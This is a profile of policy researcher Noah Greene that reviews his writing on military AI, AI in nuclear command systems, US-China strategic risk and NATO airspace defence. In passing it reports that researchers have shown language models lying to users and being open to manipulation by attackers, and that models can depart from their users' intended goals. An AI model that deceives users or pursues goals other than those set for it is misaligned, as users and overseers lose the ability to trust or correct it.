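# Noah Greene: career and published views on military AI, nuclear risk and European AI policy

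## Education, work at CNAS and move to CEPA

Noah Greene is an American policy researcher who writes on military artificial intelligence, nuclear risk and European security. Military AI covers any AI system that armed forces can use, from software that sifts intelligence data to weapons that choose their own targets. Greene works at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank focused on the transatlantic alliance. He previously worked on the AI Safety and Stability Project as a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, which focuses on defence and foreign policy.

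Greene's published record is small, and he shares a good part of it with co-authors. It is of interest mainly because think tanks tend to present their research under the names of senior fellows, so outsiders learn little about who did what. His record from CNAS includes signed comments, joint submissions, some articles of his own and a panel he moderated. From these, a reader can work out what an AI safety project in the Washington defence world produced and what work its most junior staff did.

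### Degrees and posts

Greene earned a bachelor's degree in political science at the University of Alabama and a master's in public policy and administration at Northwestern University, where he specialised in global policy. According to CEPA, his research there covered foreign policy decision-making, international negotiations, European affairs and international institutions. Neither degree is technical, and his later writing reflects this by treating AI mostly as a matter of diplomacy and alliances. He then worked as a teaching assistant on the same master's programme. According to his CNAS staff biography, *Noah Greene*, he helped with instruction, handled daily administration and reviewed student assignments alongside the professor.

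Greene was at CNAS by 1 March 2023, when Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, published an article by him. His Lawfare contributor page, *Noah Greene*, gives his title as "project assistant". By 2 November 2023 he was a research assistant. CNAS was still publishing work with his name on it on 26 November 2024, and still listed him as staff in April 2025. On 20 November 2025 CEPA published work by him as a senior program officer. He therefore probably moved between April and November 2025, though he may have left CNAS a little earlier, since think tanks are often slow to update their staff pages.

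Alongside these jobs, he has held a fellowship at the Blackburn Institute, at his old university in Alabama, and a junior associate fellowship at the NATO Defense College, the alliance's school for officers and officials. For the NATO fellowship, he wrote a 2024 paper on AI in nuclear command systems. Besides Lawfare, he has written for Tech Policy Press, Encompass Europe and other outlets, partly on how Britain, France and the EU handle AI.

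### The AI Safety and Stability Project

CNAS describes two worries behind the project in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability*. The first is that AI systems have safety and security flaws and can fail unexpectedly. The second is that, because military competition is interactive, one country's decision to field such a system changes the risks for everyone else. This second worry concerns strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first or feels pushed into doing so. CNAS wanted to explore remedies including confidence-building measures, such as advance notification or a hotline, which make rival states less likely to misread each other.

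The work had five strands. Two concerned how China and Russia make decisions about military AI. A third covered how the US Department of Defense tests and evaluates AI systems, and a fourth covered catastrophic failures, including accidents and unauthorised use. The last was compute governance, the idea that governments can steer AI development through the specialised chips it needs. The funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has long supported work on AI risk.

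Five of CNAS's research programs took part in the project, covering technology, defence, the Indo-Pacific, transatlantic security and economics (Greene's own biography puts the number at four). Nearly everyone on the project belonged to one of these programs and gave the project part of their time. Only two people on the staff list had the project in their job titles: Michael Depp, a research associate, and Greene. Greene's job was to coordinate research across the programs with Paul Scharre, the executive vice president and director of studies, and to make sure that everything ran smoothly, according to Encompass Europe's *Noah Greene*. He also did his own research on military uses of AI in the United States, Europe, Russia and China, and on European decisions about AI more broadly.

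Greene published with colleagues from across CNAS. Scharre is the best known of them, for *Four Battlegrounds*, his book on AI and power. Jacob Stokes, of the Indo-Pacific program, and Alexander Sullivan wrote the project's July 2023 report on US-China military AI, with Greene as the junior contributor. Janet Egan and Caleb Withers worked in the technology program.

CNAS's *Sharper* (2023), a digest published on 26 July 2023, contained no new research but collected short extracts from staff writing on AI: the US-China report, a response to a White House request for information, several pieces on chip controls, and a paragraph from Greene's Lawfare article. It put a junior assistant's argument on the same page as Scharre's, and that exposure is a fair part of what a think tank can offer someone at that stage. Greene also moderated CNAS's *Make Room* (2023), an hour-long panel on AI governance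 and national security held on 2 November 2023. The speakers were an analyst from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a staff member of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and an independent analyst.

CNAS's *Noteworthy*, published on 25 October 2024, is a better guide to the division of labour. It is an annotated copy of President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, in which twelve staff members commented under their own names. Withers wrote about frontier models and how to test them, Egan about data centres and the theft of model weights, and Bill Drexel mostly about China. Greene wrote two comments, both on European allies.

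His first comment concerns a passage on barriers to sharing AI models with partners. Greene noted that the American and British AI safety institutes had agreed that April to develop tests together, but called this only a beginning. He wanted Washington to exempt some European allies from more of the rules that block technology sharing, and to share technology through NATO. He did not name the rules, so the proposal is hard to assess. His second comment is better. The memorandum called for developing AI capabilities jointly with allies, and Greene agreed that this spreads the cost and helps forces work together. But he noted that joint projects are slow and that each added country makes them slower. He proposed that allies build cheaper, less sophisticated systems together, and said a government in a hurry would have to accept some risk.

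A month later, on 26 November 2024, CNAS published advice to the French government, *Guidance for the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris*. Depp, Egan and colleagues (2024) asked for concrete results after a run of summits that had mostly produced declarations. They wanted governments to invest together in evaluating advanced models and to agree on compute thresholds, the amounts of training computation above which a model gets closer scrutiny. They also wanted research into verification, so that a state or company could prove what its chips were doing without revealing secrets. They recommended that existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization handle AI in their own fields, and that diplomats stop trying to negotiate a single consensus statement. Greene is one of four signatories, and the text has no separate credits, so none of these positions can be attributed to him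 alone. The passages on compute and evaluations closely resemble what Egan and Withers had written under their own names in October.

CNAS has since renamed the project *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*. It no longer includes the transatlantic program or the strand on Russia, and now covers economic policy tools and the risk of losing control of AI agents. Greene's interests in Europe and Russia would have fit the new project less well, although he has published nothing that connects his departure with the change.

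### The Lawfare article on autonomous nuclear weapons

In March 2023 Greene published his earliest argument on AI and nuclear weapons, the single-author article *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (Greene, 2023). In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the US Department of Defense had promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. A human in the loop means that a person must take part in a decision before a system acts on it. Greene welcomed the promise but argued that it would not last by itself. In his view, the United States can keep the promise partly because it does not see other nuclear powers building autonomous systems, and it would lose that reason for restraint if they started.

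He therefore proposed a treaty banning research and development of semi-autonomous and fully autonomous nuclear weapons. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) would lead the talks among nuclear-armed states. The United States, Russia and China would meet first, followed by a summit with Britain and France. He had little hope for the existing UN discussions on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014 and had produced eleven non-binding principles. He argued that states hold back because none wants to give up the advantage of moving first.

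Greene ranks the dangers by how much the machine does. He ranks highest a weapon that finds its own targets and fires on them without approval, followed by one that fires by itself after a person has locked in the target. He knew of no existing weapon of either kind. His historical example is Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to retaliate if an attack killed the leadership. Once a person had switched it on, sensors checked for signs of a nuclear strike and the system tried to reach the high command. If nobody answered, the decision to launch passed to a designated officer.

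That example is a problem for the proposal because Perimeter fits neither of Greene's two categories. He calls it semi-autonomous, but by his own account a human made the final decision. A treaty would have to specify which category such a system belongs in, and Russia would care a great deal about that.

He imagines the year 2050 to show what might happen without a treaty. Russia and China have deployed autonomous missiles, and the Pentagon has abandoned its promise and done the same. North Korea, fearing its leader's assassination, has deployed nuclear missiles that are automatically cleared to fire when sensors detect a seismic shock, so an earthquake or a faulty sensor could start a war. He contrasts this with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer warning of American missiles to be false. The scenario is vivid and illustrates arms races well. But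 its most frightening weapon belongs to North Korea, and the article's diplomatic steps go no further than a summit of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which do not include North Korea.

Greene raises the objection that great powers on such bad terms will not sign anything. He answers that the United States and the Soviet Union reached nuclear agreements at the height of the Cold War, citing the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His reply is sound on the politics but less helpful on verification, which the article does not discuss. Other states can detect a nuclear test from the shock or the fallout, but research on launch software happens on computers that no government would open to inspectors. Greene signed up to the general principle in November 2024, when Depp and colleagues told the French government that without verification states have less reason to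 cooperate or to keep their word. A workshop in April 2025 found that no existing framework credibly deals with certifying and verifying AI in military systems, let alone nuclear ones, as its hosts reported in IST's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025).

Governments have so far achieved much less than a treaty. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not binding, as the Center for AI Policy pointed out in *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* (2024), and it does not restrict research. Greene's complaint about the American promise of 2022, that it holds only while circumstances favour it, applies here too. Still, two of the three governments he wanted at the first meeting agreed on the principle he thought most promising, despite poor relations between them.

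Greene has kept working on the subject since leaving CNAS. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the Californian think tank that hosted the 2025 workshop, runs an initiative on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. IST's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (1 June 2026) lists Greene as one of twenty members of a group on global perspectives, led by Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI. IST planned to deliver the initiative's recommendations by late 2026. The initiative covers more risks than the Lawfare article, including shorter decision times and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement. Both can do damage while a human is still formally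 in the loop.

### European defence at CEPA

At CEPA, Greene helps to run the Transatlantic Defense and Security Program. His portfolio covers all of Europe and every defence topic from NATO's institutions to military technology, so AI is now one subject among many. As in his previous post, much of the work is organisational. CEPA's *Transatlantic Defense and Security* lists dozens of fellows, many of them senior, but only a handful of staff who run the program.

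His first substantial piece there, *A Necessary Air of Venom: Hardening NATO's Airspace*, is about air defense rather than AI. He wrote it with Chris Hoeft, an intern on the program, using a dataset that CEPA staff compiled from open sources and conflict-event records. The dataset links more than 70 violations of airspace in NATO countries and Moldova since February 2022 to Russian drones, missiles, combat aircraft and support aircraft. Hoeft and Greene argue that Russia gains a good deal from these flights and loses little. Its pilots get experience, its planners learn how NATO reacts, and European governments spend time and money responding. They also argue that if incursions become routine, NATO could mistake the start of a real attack for another incursion and lose time working out what was happening.

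They want every NATO head of government to declare that their country reserves the right to shoot down any intruding aircraft, manned or not, that fails to answer. They also want fighter pilots to be authorised in advance to do so when other methods have failed. For the longer term, they recommend cheaper defences, such as interceptor drones and anti-aircraft guns, as well as mobile detection systems and transferring older combat aircraft to the Baltic states, which have none. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, has since cited the article to support the view that such incursions are more than passing irritants.

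The count of 70 includes both confirmed and suspected Russian aircraft, and a drone that strays across a border counts the same as a deliberate fighter flight. Hoeft and Greene infer from the variety of aircraft that the incursions are not accidents and that a central command probably ordered many of them. That is plausible for the fighters but much less certain for the drones. The distinction matters because they recommend authorising pilots in advance to fire, which saves time by removing a decision from superiors who might have asked whether the intruder was lost. A person still fires the weapon, so this is very different from the autonomous weapons in the Lawfare article, but the trade-off between speed and review is much the same, and in 2025 Greene favoured speed. He and Hoeft say that governments must prepare for the consequences of killing Russian aircrew, but they do not say what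 those preparations would be.

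## The 2023 report on US-China military AI

Nearly five months after the Lawfare article, CNAS published a much bigger work, *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), credited to Stokes and Sullivan "with Noah Greene". At think tanks, "with" usually marks someone who contributed enough to be named but did not lead the work. Greene's contribution could have been anything from background research to drafting whole sections. The nine recommendations do not include the treaty he had proposed in March, so the senior authors probably chose the policy positions. It is safest to attribute the arguments to all three.

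Stokes partly adapted the report for *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), his testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He told the commissioners that the policy views were solely his, so Greene is not responsible for them.

The report is about strategic risk, which Stokes, Sullivan and Greene define as an increased risk of armed conflict, or of the threat of nuclear war, between Washington and Beijing. They drew the wording from a June 2021 statement on strategic stability by the American and Russian presidents. They avoided the term "strategic stability" itself because, they say, it has many competing definitions, some of which cover only certain aspects of the nuclear balance. Their term is broader and would include a drone collision that leads to shooting, even if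 no nuclear weapons are involved.

### China's aims and obstacles

Chinese leaders want AI to boost growth, ease social problems and secure the Communist Party's rule. They also expect it to help them reach their goal of a "world-class" military by the middle of the century. They use the term "intelligentization" for building AI and other new technologies into the armed forces to gain an edge over the United States. Stokes described it to the commission as the last of three stages, after mechanization (fielding modern equipment) and informatization (linking that equipment through networks such as GPS). In 2020 China decided to pursue all three at once and set 2027 as the date for faster progress.

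The People's Liberation Army (PLA) sees the networks that connect American forces as a weakness, and its planners would rather attack satellite links, data connections and supply systems than fight ship against ship. The PLA wants to use AI to find the weak links during a war, which requires collecting and sorting information at a speed only computers can match. Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, the armed forces also adopt useful technology from private companies, including some developed with foreign partners. Beijing argues that this gives it an advantage over Washington. Stokes was less sure, and said that the policy's real scope was unclear.

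The report gives several reasons to doubt that China would get everything it wanted from military AI. Export controls could deny it advanced chips. It could copy or steal older technology, but intelligentization requires inventing new weapons and new ways to use them. Stokes also pointed to a shortage of skilled people, corruption, and the role of the Strategic Support Force. That branch then seemed to control most of the PLA's AI work and might not want to share it. Money could also run short as the many ships and aircraft China has bought age and cost more to maintain.

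One political obstacle is that the Chinese Communist Party insists on controlling the military and may not trust modern AI models, which are hard to predict or explain. Stokes noted that the desire for control could also encourage the use of AI, since leaders who distrust their officers might prefer a machine they can program. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that many of the Chinese experts surveyed had misgivings about using untrustworthy AI in war and complained about poor military data, sensors and testing.

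### Five pathways to conflict

The report centers on five "pathways", or causal links between a use of military AI and a higher risk of war. Stokes explained the steps in his testimony.

He thought AI was most likely to raise the risk of conflict in a mundane way, by making China's military more effective. AI can improve maintenance, logistics, training and staff work, which gives China more military power for each renminbi it spends. It can also improve weapons, such as uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside a piloted one. No single improvement would be decisive, but together they could tip the military balance in Beijing's favour, and the risk of conflict could then rise, presumably because Chinese leaders would become more confident of winning a war, most obviously one over Taiwan.

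AI can also worsen leaders' decisions in a crisis. It speeds up events, leaving them less time to think. It can give them bad information, for example when a system misreads its data and an official passes the result up to them. And it makes large propaganda campaigns cheaper, which tempts governments to interfere in each other's debates when clear thinking matters most.

Uncrewed autonomous systems could start a fight in several ways. A leader may deliberately escalate by sending a drone where he would not risk a pilot. He may send one without hostile intent, but the other side may consider it a provocation. The drone may also malfunction. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) contains much the same argument, that heavy use of autonomous weapons makes it easier for major powers to start a conflict.

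In intelligence and surveillance, AI is best at finding patterns in huge amounts of sensor data. It can also make new kinds of spying practical, such as some surveillance balloons, in areas where states have agreed on few rules. The worst case involves nuclear forces. Stokes said AI, perhaps combined with new sensors, might eventually track mobile missile launchers and even submarines. A country that could no longer hide its missiles would have to worry that an enemy could destroy them in a first strike. He described such tracking as theoretical in 2024 but possibly feasible in the medium term.

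The last pathway involves command, control and communications, the systems that connect commanders to their forces. AI could help the PLA coordinate its own units and cut the links between American ones. If both sides can do this, a commander who expects to lose contact with his missiles has a reason to fire them while he still can. Stokes called this "use or lose" pressure. He expected China to use AI first for cyberattacks on enemy networks, then for controlling drones and planning battles, and to hesitate longest before using it for strategic decisions.

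An invented example shows how these dangers can combine. During Chinese naval exercises near Taiwan, an American commander sends an uncrewed aircraft to follow a Chinese destroyer, closer than he would send a crewed one. Its software misjudges a turn and the aircraft hits the ship, killing two sailors. A Chinese system that sorts sensor data labels the collision an attack and produces a list of targets. American software then detects Chinese radars switching on and reports preparations to fire. Each side now has a few minutes to respond to software reports that the other is attacking or about to attack. Neither president wanted a fight, and people are making all the decisions, but they have bad information and no time to check it.

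Chinese analysts also fear that a malfunction could be mistaken for an attack. Governments may find it harder to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, according to an essay published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing.

The list is biased. The report defines strategic risk neutrally between the two countries, but its first pathway covers only improvements that give China an edge. Stokes himself reported that Chinese experts worry about American AI undermining their nuclear deterrent, and that this may be one reason China is expanding its arsenal. An American lead can therefore also raise strategic risk as the report defines it. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, avoided this problem by sorting the dangers by outcome, into miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. The CNAS list is more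 useful to a Pentagon official who wants to know which office has the problem, but a single accident, like the one off Taiwan, can fall into several of its categories.

### "Incremental and narrow"

Stokes and colleagues expected most changes from AI in the near and middle term to be "incremental and narrow". They thought some later changes could be "revolutionary and general", and that a breakthrough might surprise the United States because of China's secrecy. They didn't say how many years each period covered, which makes the forecast hard to refute.

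Journalists used the report selectively. Wang's *China's military AI advances likely to raise risk of US conflict*, in the South China Morning Post, covered it under a headline that included the word "revolutionary", although the article also gave the cautious half of the forecast and mentioned China's obstacles. *How AI is changing warfare* (2024), a press article that CNAS reposted, used Stokes as evidence that China was slow, quoting his testimony that none of the PLA's lethal weapons seemed to have meaningful autonomy from AI. Stokes had also repeated the report's forecast to the commission almost word for word.

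CSET researchers have since studied thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, and separately 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in the same two years. An earlier CSET study, which Stokes cited, covered 343 equipment contracts and found that the PLA was interested in uses ranging from predictive maintenance to automated target recognition. The samples are too different to give a growth rate, but they leave little doubt that the PLA is now buying AI on a large scale. Contract records do not show whether the products work or whether commanders would trust them in battle.

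The same caution applies to the military parade that China held in September 2025. According to QOSHE's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), the main attractions were uncrewed ground vehicles, air and underwater drones, and autonomous jets that fly with piloted aircraft. Stokes had warned that an uncrewed vehicle is not necessarily autonomous, since someone may be steering it remotely. The parade fits the forecast by his standard, because he had also classed such jets as an evolutionary improvement and said that transforming air combat would probably require aircraft that fight without any human pilot nearby.

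Later accounts of AI in combat fit the 2023 report less well. In *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (Breaking Defense, 2025), Stokes, Scharre and their CNAS colleague Josh Wallin wrote that armed forces from Ukraine to Gaza were using AI to process information and identify targets. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes AI as already built into a growing number of deployed weapons and into platforms that help coordinate battles. It argues that these weapons carry risks of their own and need a separate legal definition from older autonomous weapons.

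General-purpose models are a bigger problem for the word "narrow", because a single model can write code, summarise intelligence and draft a plan. The 2023 report described major developments in AI as largely confined to civilian life. By April 2026, an article in Foreign Policy (2026) was treating large language models as a military problem, because attackers can manipulate them and researchers have shown them lying to their users. The article also mentioned a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, partly over autonomous weapons.

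The report's word "incremental" has held up better, because armies change more slowly than software. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* puts China's open models only three to seven months behind the best American ones, but argues that the gap hardly matters when armed forces need years to turn a new model into a battlefield advantage. If so, the report was roughly right about the pace of military change but underestimated how general the technology would become. There is still very little public evidence about what the PLA has in service, as opposed to what it has ordered or put on parade.

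### What Washington should do

The report sorts the possible responses into three groups. The United States can limit China's military AI while improving its own. It can manage its own systems responsibly, whatever China does. And it can use diplomacy, with China alone or with many states.

Two of the report's nine recommendations are to constrain China's progress in AI for military and repressive purposes and to keep American military AI at the cutting edge. Another is for Washington to develop norms and good practice for military AI and then follow them. The largest group is diplomatic. The report recommends that the United States work on military AI with allies and in multilateral institutions, which later became Greene's own subject, and negotiate confidence-building measures with China. It also recommends that the United States keep pursuing general crisis channels with Beijing and make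 military AI a central part of talks on nuclear weapons.

One of the remaining two is to reduce dangers that AI did not create but could make worse through its speed and unpredictability. This is sensible, because the collision off Taiwan would be far less dangerous if the two navies were not already operating so close together. The other is to put more intelligence effort into finding out what Chinese military AI can do, which still looks right because public evidence remains scarce.

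The report recommends that Washington hold China back, build up its own forces and persuade China to accept limits, all at the same time. It calls for keeping each effort under control, with constraints on China that are bold but narrow so that they do not become self-defeating. Stokes added that Washington must coordinate these constraints with allies and remember that most innovation in AI comes from companies. He also told the commissioners to keep their expectations of talks with China modest. The two governments could begin by ranking military uses of AI by risk, exchanging selected information on how they test systems, and keeping humans in the loop for nuclear actions. In 2025 Stokes, Scharre and Wallin defended the combination again, writing that the United States should seek superiority and still work with China where the two countries share an interest.

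Two governments can compete over who has the better drone and still both want to prevent a faulty one from starting a war. But cooperation works only for dangers that neither side wants. Stokes thought the most likely pathway was a gradual shift in the military balance. Each side wants that shift in its own favour, and a hotline will not help with that.

Critics who favour restraint would change the American half of the policy. *A.I. Joe* (2024), by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, calls on the United States to pledge not to develop or deploy autonomous weapons and to support a global treaty banning them. That would remove one source of China's fear, but Beijing's position on such weapons is ambiguous enough that it could keep building them. The Tsinghua essay similarly objects that treating technology as a security contest deepens mistrust until the talks become part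 of the contest too.

Sceptics of diplomacy, including some at CNAS, have the opposite worry. In June 2023 the centre published staff comments, with Wallin (2023) among the named authors, on an American invitation to China to join US norms for military AI. One staff member predicted that the invitation would achieve little and was really meant to reassure partners. *Red Lines*, a later CNAS report, goes further and argues that the most significant risks of Chinese AI come from the political system that builds and uses it. If that is right, no agreement about the technology can remove those risks, and Washington can rely on Beijing's promises only as far as it can verify them.

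### Talks since 2023

Events have been kinder to the authors than either group of critics might have expected. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI, and a year later they issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Under Donald Trump the talks have continued. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. (The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".)

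The incident channel is close to what the CNAS report had recommended, though nothing shows that the report influenced it. The channel was still unfinished in mid-November, when the two governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes two different promises, first about "any military decisions" and then about not launching a "major military operation" without a human. The narrower version would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a person had ordered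 the operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent insisted that the competition had nothing to do with the pledge. The timing supports the report's claim that Washington can constrain China and negotiate with it in the same week. It may also help explain why the pledge is vague, since rivals find it easiest to agree on a principle that does not yet require them to give anything up.

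The pledge would not have prevented the collision off Taiwan, where people made every decision, but better communication between the two armed forces might have. Their crisis communication group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Neither government mentioned AI in its account of the meeting.

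*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes a more specific proposal, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement under which states would share information about deployed military systems that use machine learning. It is modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to stop their navies provoking each other. The United States and China already have a working group that could take this on. While the two presidents were in Shenzhen, American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai to review the rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft (Global Times, *China, US militaries hold working group meeting*, 2026).

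## AI in nuclear command systems

Greene returned to nuclear weapons in November 2024, twenty months after the Lawfare article, with *Controlling the danger* (Greene, 2024), a paper for the NATO Defense College. It is his main sole-authored work on AI risk. The paper is entirely about nuclear command, which had been part of one of the five pathways in the 2023 CNAS report.

Greene opens *Controlling the danger*, in a paragraph reproduced on CNAS's page for the paper (CNAS, 2024), by saying that debates about military AI often come down to four questions: what its advantages are, what its risks are, how governments can balance the two, and how they can stop the risks from growing into a greater crisis. He calls the questions simple and the answers murky. He then focuses on one risk, the further integration of AI and autonomous tools into the NC3 networks of nuclear-armed states.

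### From automation to machine learning

Greene starts with earlier uses of AI in NC3. Automation in these systems is decades old, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025) also explains. Greene's 2023 example, the Soviet Perimeter system, is an extreme case. American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the report of an expert workshop, found that AI was already used in early warning and signals processing.

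Older automation follows rules written by engineers, such as sounding an alarm when a heat reading passes a set level. Machine learning systems instead learn rules from examples, so they can pick up patterns that no engineer thought of and can also fail in unforeseen ways.

A nuclear decision passes through several stages. Sensors pick up a signal, officers judge whether it is an attack, staff prepare options, a leader decides, and the order travels to the crews. AI could help at any of these stages, and most official interest is in the early ones. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) reports that General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, spoke of using AI to automate data collection, speed up processing and share data faster with allies.

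### How things could go wrong

Greene takes three categories of risk from existing research: technical risks, pitfalls in human-machine teaming, and threats to strategic stability.

A technical failure can begin when a model analyzing satellite images detects an object that is not there, an error engineers call a hallucination. These models are opaque, so an officer who doubts the result cannot easily find out what produced it. If the error passes to the next system in the chain, a missile that does not exist becomes part of a threat assessment and then a reason to prepare a strike. Saltini and Pan add that an enemy could cause such errors through a cyberattack, and that current models can depart from their users' intended goals.

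In the Lawfare article, Greene also gives an earlier example of this failure, the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov rejected in 1983. Soviet software had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Machine learning has an additional problem because there are no data from a real large-scale nuclear attack. Engineers have to train and test models on simulations, which may not resemble a real attack.

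Human-machine teaming can go wrong even when the machine works as designed. If a warning system gives correct answers for years, its operators may stop checking them closely because checking has never changed the result. When a false alarm arrives, the duty officer still has the authority to reject it but has lost the habit of checking. Conversely, operators who have seen a system make mistakes may ignore it when it is right.

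Lack of time makes both errors more likely. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and detecting it, confirming it and briefing the president take up much of that time. The Federation's 2025 workshop treated time pressure as what makes AI outputs risky. Ford (2026) fears in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that operators may end up merely approving what a machine recommends.

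Strategic stability can suffer even if every machine and operator performs well. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how a government that fears falling behind may hand more of its command system to machines. It may also adopt launch on warning, the practice of firing before an enemy's missiles land. A rival that sees the change has a reason to speed up as well, which leaves both sides less time to correct a mistake. The study also lists AI-enabled conventional weapons among the dangers, because they could threaten the command networks on which nuclear forces depend.

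Saltini and Pan expect that a state that feels at a disadvantage may accept a riskier system in return for faster decisions. Greene's 2050 scenario describes a race of this kind. Better engineering would help least in such a race, because states would be more tempted to rely on a more reliable system.

### Declarations, reports and a treaty

Greene's possible solutions are international political declarations, UN-level reporting, and a "limited purpose" treaty on AI-enabled nuclear weapons. These are more gradual than the research ban he proposed in 2023, and "limited purpose" suggests a narrower treaty.

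Declarations are the easiest of these, because a government can issue one without changing any equipment. Several already existed when his paper came out. In a 2022 working paper for the review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, Britain and the United States had promised to keep humans in control of all critical actions. The United States had issued a political declaration on military AI in 2023 for other states to endorse, and a summit in Seoul had mentioned nuclear weapons in its "Blueprint for Action" in September 2024. Sixty countries backed the blueprint, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025), but the United States, Britain and France were the only permanent members of the Security Council to do so. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025) found no framework devoted solely to AI and nuclear weapons, and observed that governments'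 approaches all centred on keeping a human in the loop.

On 16 November 2024, nine days after Greene's paper appeared, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve their safety. Greene had just recommended this kind of declaration, but his paper was too recent to have influenced it much.

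The Lima statement is narrower than the American promise of 2022. That promise covers actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, so it extends to the warnings and analysis that reach the president. Because the Lima statement covers only the decision itself, a government could let software detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response without breaking it, as long as a person gave the order. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, treat the agreement as only a starting point.

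Reporting to the UN would require more of governments, because they would have to describe what they are doing. States already report their imports and exports of conventional arms to a UN register. Those reports can be partly checked against each other, since one country's export is another's import. AI in a command system leaves no matching record abroad, so other governments would have to take each report largely on trust. Reports could still be useful, because they would give diplomats something specific to question, and officials who had to describe their safeguards might notice gaps in them.

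The choice of forum could also cause problems. In *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, Rand (2024) warned that overly general discussion of AI might be unproductive, or even weaken the consensus on reducing nuclear risks when states badly need one. This warning applies more to a vague duty to report on "AI" than to a short list of precise questions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would be an obvious group to draft such a list, but their long-running dialogue on nuclear risk did not cover AI as of February 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

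A treaty would be binding, but it raises the hardest problem, which is verification. Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy at Stanford University, set out several principles for thinking about AI and nuclear weapons in the Texas National Security Review. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, considers international limits unlikely because verification would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell what software does by looking at the computer that holds it, and its owner can replace the software soon after they leave.

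A narrow treaty has better prospects than the research ban of 2023 because it could regulate the last step before launch without regulating the software. States might promise, for example, that no missile can fire until two people have turned keys or entered codes by hand. Inspectors could in principle examine that hardware, but they would also learn how a rival's launch system works, so a nuclear-armed state is unlikely to give them access.

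Lin proposes that each country reduce the risks from its own use of AI. Greene's solutions are all international, so this is their clearest disagreement. Lin's case is stronger on what can happen soon, because a government can fix its own system without anyone else's agreement. But the race that Greene fears depends on what rivals do, and no country can fix a rival's system on its own.

### When a person only approves

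Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan, both of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, published their case against relying on human control three weeks after the Lima statement. They accept that people should stay in charge, but object that keeping a machine from launching missiles by itself does little to prevent the likelier accidents, in which a person orders a launch because of bad information. They argue that promises of human control create a false sense of security.

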